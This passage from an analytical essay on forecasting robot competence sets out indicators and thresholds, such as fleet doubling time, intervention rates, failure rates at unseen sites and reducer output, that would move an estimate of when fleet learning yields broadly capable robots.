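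The results of robotics expert surveys depend on who is asked. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that experts on average expected 39 per cent of the time spent on a domestic task to be automatable within ten years. Japanese male experts were notably pessimistic, which the researchers linked to the division of housework in Japan. Such answers reflect assumptions about households as well as technology, and they do not include a separate estimate for fleet learning.

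A forecaster who starts from a published date should also avoid counting shared learning twice. The Metaculus forecasters already knew that companies pool data, and some probably expect fleets to grow. Subtracting another 3.3 years for pooling would be a mistake unless there is reason to think they ignored it. New evidence should change the estimate only to the extent that it differs from what they expected.

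### Signs that should change an estimate

The thresholds below are judgements, chosen to separate the model's faster and slower cases. They apply only to robots doing paid work, because robots sold for shows or research provide little evidence of whether data from deployed robots improves them enough to lead to more deployment.

| Sign | Reason to expect competence sooner | Reason to expect it later |
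|---|---|---|
| Failures at unseen sites | Each doubling of a fleet cuts them by 30 per cent or more | Each doubling cuts them by 10 per cent or less |
| Interventions | Fewer than one per robot-hour at new sites | More than six per robot-hour after a year of work |
| Training data from paid work | More than half of a leading developer's effective hours | Less than a tenth, two years after it has 1,000 robots at work |
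| Size of working fleets | Doubles at least every 12 months for three years | Takes more than 24 months to double |
| Data for a new task | Under an hour of robot data for 90 per cent success | Still hundreds of demonstrations for each task |
| World output of high-precision reducers | At least ten times the 2026 level by 2030 | Less than double the 2026 level by 2028 |

Success at unseen sites is the most informative sign, because it shows whether what robots learn at some sites helps them at others. If each doubling of the fleet cuts the failure rate at unseen sites by 30 per cent, α is about 0.5. If the cut is 10 per cent, α is about 0.15. The tasks must be the same at each fleet size and the training method similar. Otherwise, an improvement caused by a better model could be attributed to the larger fleet.

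The intervention thresholds are based on how much of a supervisor's time the robots take up. If each intervention takes five minutes, a person watching six robots would spend half of every hour on interventions at a rate of one per robot-hour. At six per robot-hour, a single robot would take up the same amount of time. A company can lower its intervention rate by choosing easy sites or letting robots stop without calling for help, so a drop in the rate should count as progress only if the number of completed jobs also rises.

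The share of training data that comes from robots' paid work for customers shows whether customers are financing the learning. If a leading developer still relied mostly on paid collectors several years from now, that would be evidence against Hausman's forecast for deployment data. It would not necessarily mean slow progress, because the developer might have found that human recordings work better.

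The model's date depends directly on the fleet's doubling time. When α is 0.3, a fleet that doubles every year needs 9.1 years, and one that doubles every two years needs 15.6. Three years of growth are a more reliable guide than one, since a few large orders can double a small fleet. Reducer output is an earlier indicator, because suppliers have to add capacity before robot makers can use it. Denain and Rivière consider a doubling by 2028 a reasonable minimum, and think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible if demand surges.

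How reliable a robot must be depends on its job. Epoch AI reports that robots picking items in warehouses succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, and suggests that a household robot could find a large market at about $20,000 if it did laundry and cleaning with more than 90 per cent reliability. The lower household threshold would help the flywheel, because robots could enter varied surroundings long before they were reliable enough for most factories. If robots passed 90 per cent in unfamiliar homes and families still did not buy them, a forecaster should lower the expected rate of fleet growth even though the robots had improved.

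Several of these signs are likely to move together. A price cut, for example, could enlarge the fleet and raise the share of data from paid work without any improvement in the policy. A forecaster who treated those two changes as independent signs of progress would adjust the estimate too much.

Some news should lead a forecaster to expect broad competence sooner but to consider fleet learning less important. For example, if a company with fewer than 100 robots reached 99 per cent success across many chores in unseen homes, broad competence would probably be closer than most forecasters think, but training methods and human recordings would deserve more attention than robot shipments.
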